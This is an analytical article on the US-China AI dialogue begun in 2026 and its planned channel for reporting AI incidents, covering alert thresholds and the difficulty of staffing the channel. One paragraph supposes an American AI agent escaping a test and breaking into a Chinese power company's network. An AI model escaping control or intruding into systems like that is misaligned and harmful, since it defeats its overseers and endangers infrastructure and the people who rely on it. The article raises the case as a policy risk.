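The two governments were preparing for talks on AI while American officials were deciding how firmly to warn partners away from China's organisation. They held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. It was part of the eighth round of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

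The new dialogue covers the risks and benefits of AI. The governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another round in November, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that the talks should protect both countries from dangers and prevent misunderstandings. Either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

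Holding the dialogue within trade talks helps because those negotiators meet regularly and can reach both leaders. But the two sides might then bargain over safety, so a quarrel over tariffs or Nvidia's chips could also stop the discussion of dangerous models. Economic officials may also lack the technical staff to judge an incident.

The channel is the most practical result so far. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into the network of a Chinese power company, engineers in China might trace the intrusion to the United States and mistake it for a government attack. An early call from Washington could explain what happened and help them stop the agent. This would require the company to tell its own government quickly, and officials to be willing to admit to a rival that an American system got out of control.

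Each side also has a reason to say too little, because warning that a model can defeat a certain kind of defence reveals to the other government what the model can do. A channel is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

As of 17 November, the next round of talks was still due, and public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The alert threshold will be hard to set. If it is too low, officials will start to ignore routine reports, and if it is too high, a warning may come after the other side has decided how to respond. A named office in each capital, a short list of incidents that each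 side must report and a regular test call would require little of either government, and neither would have to give up any technology.
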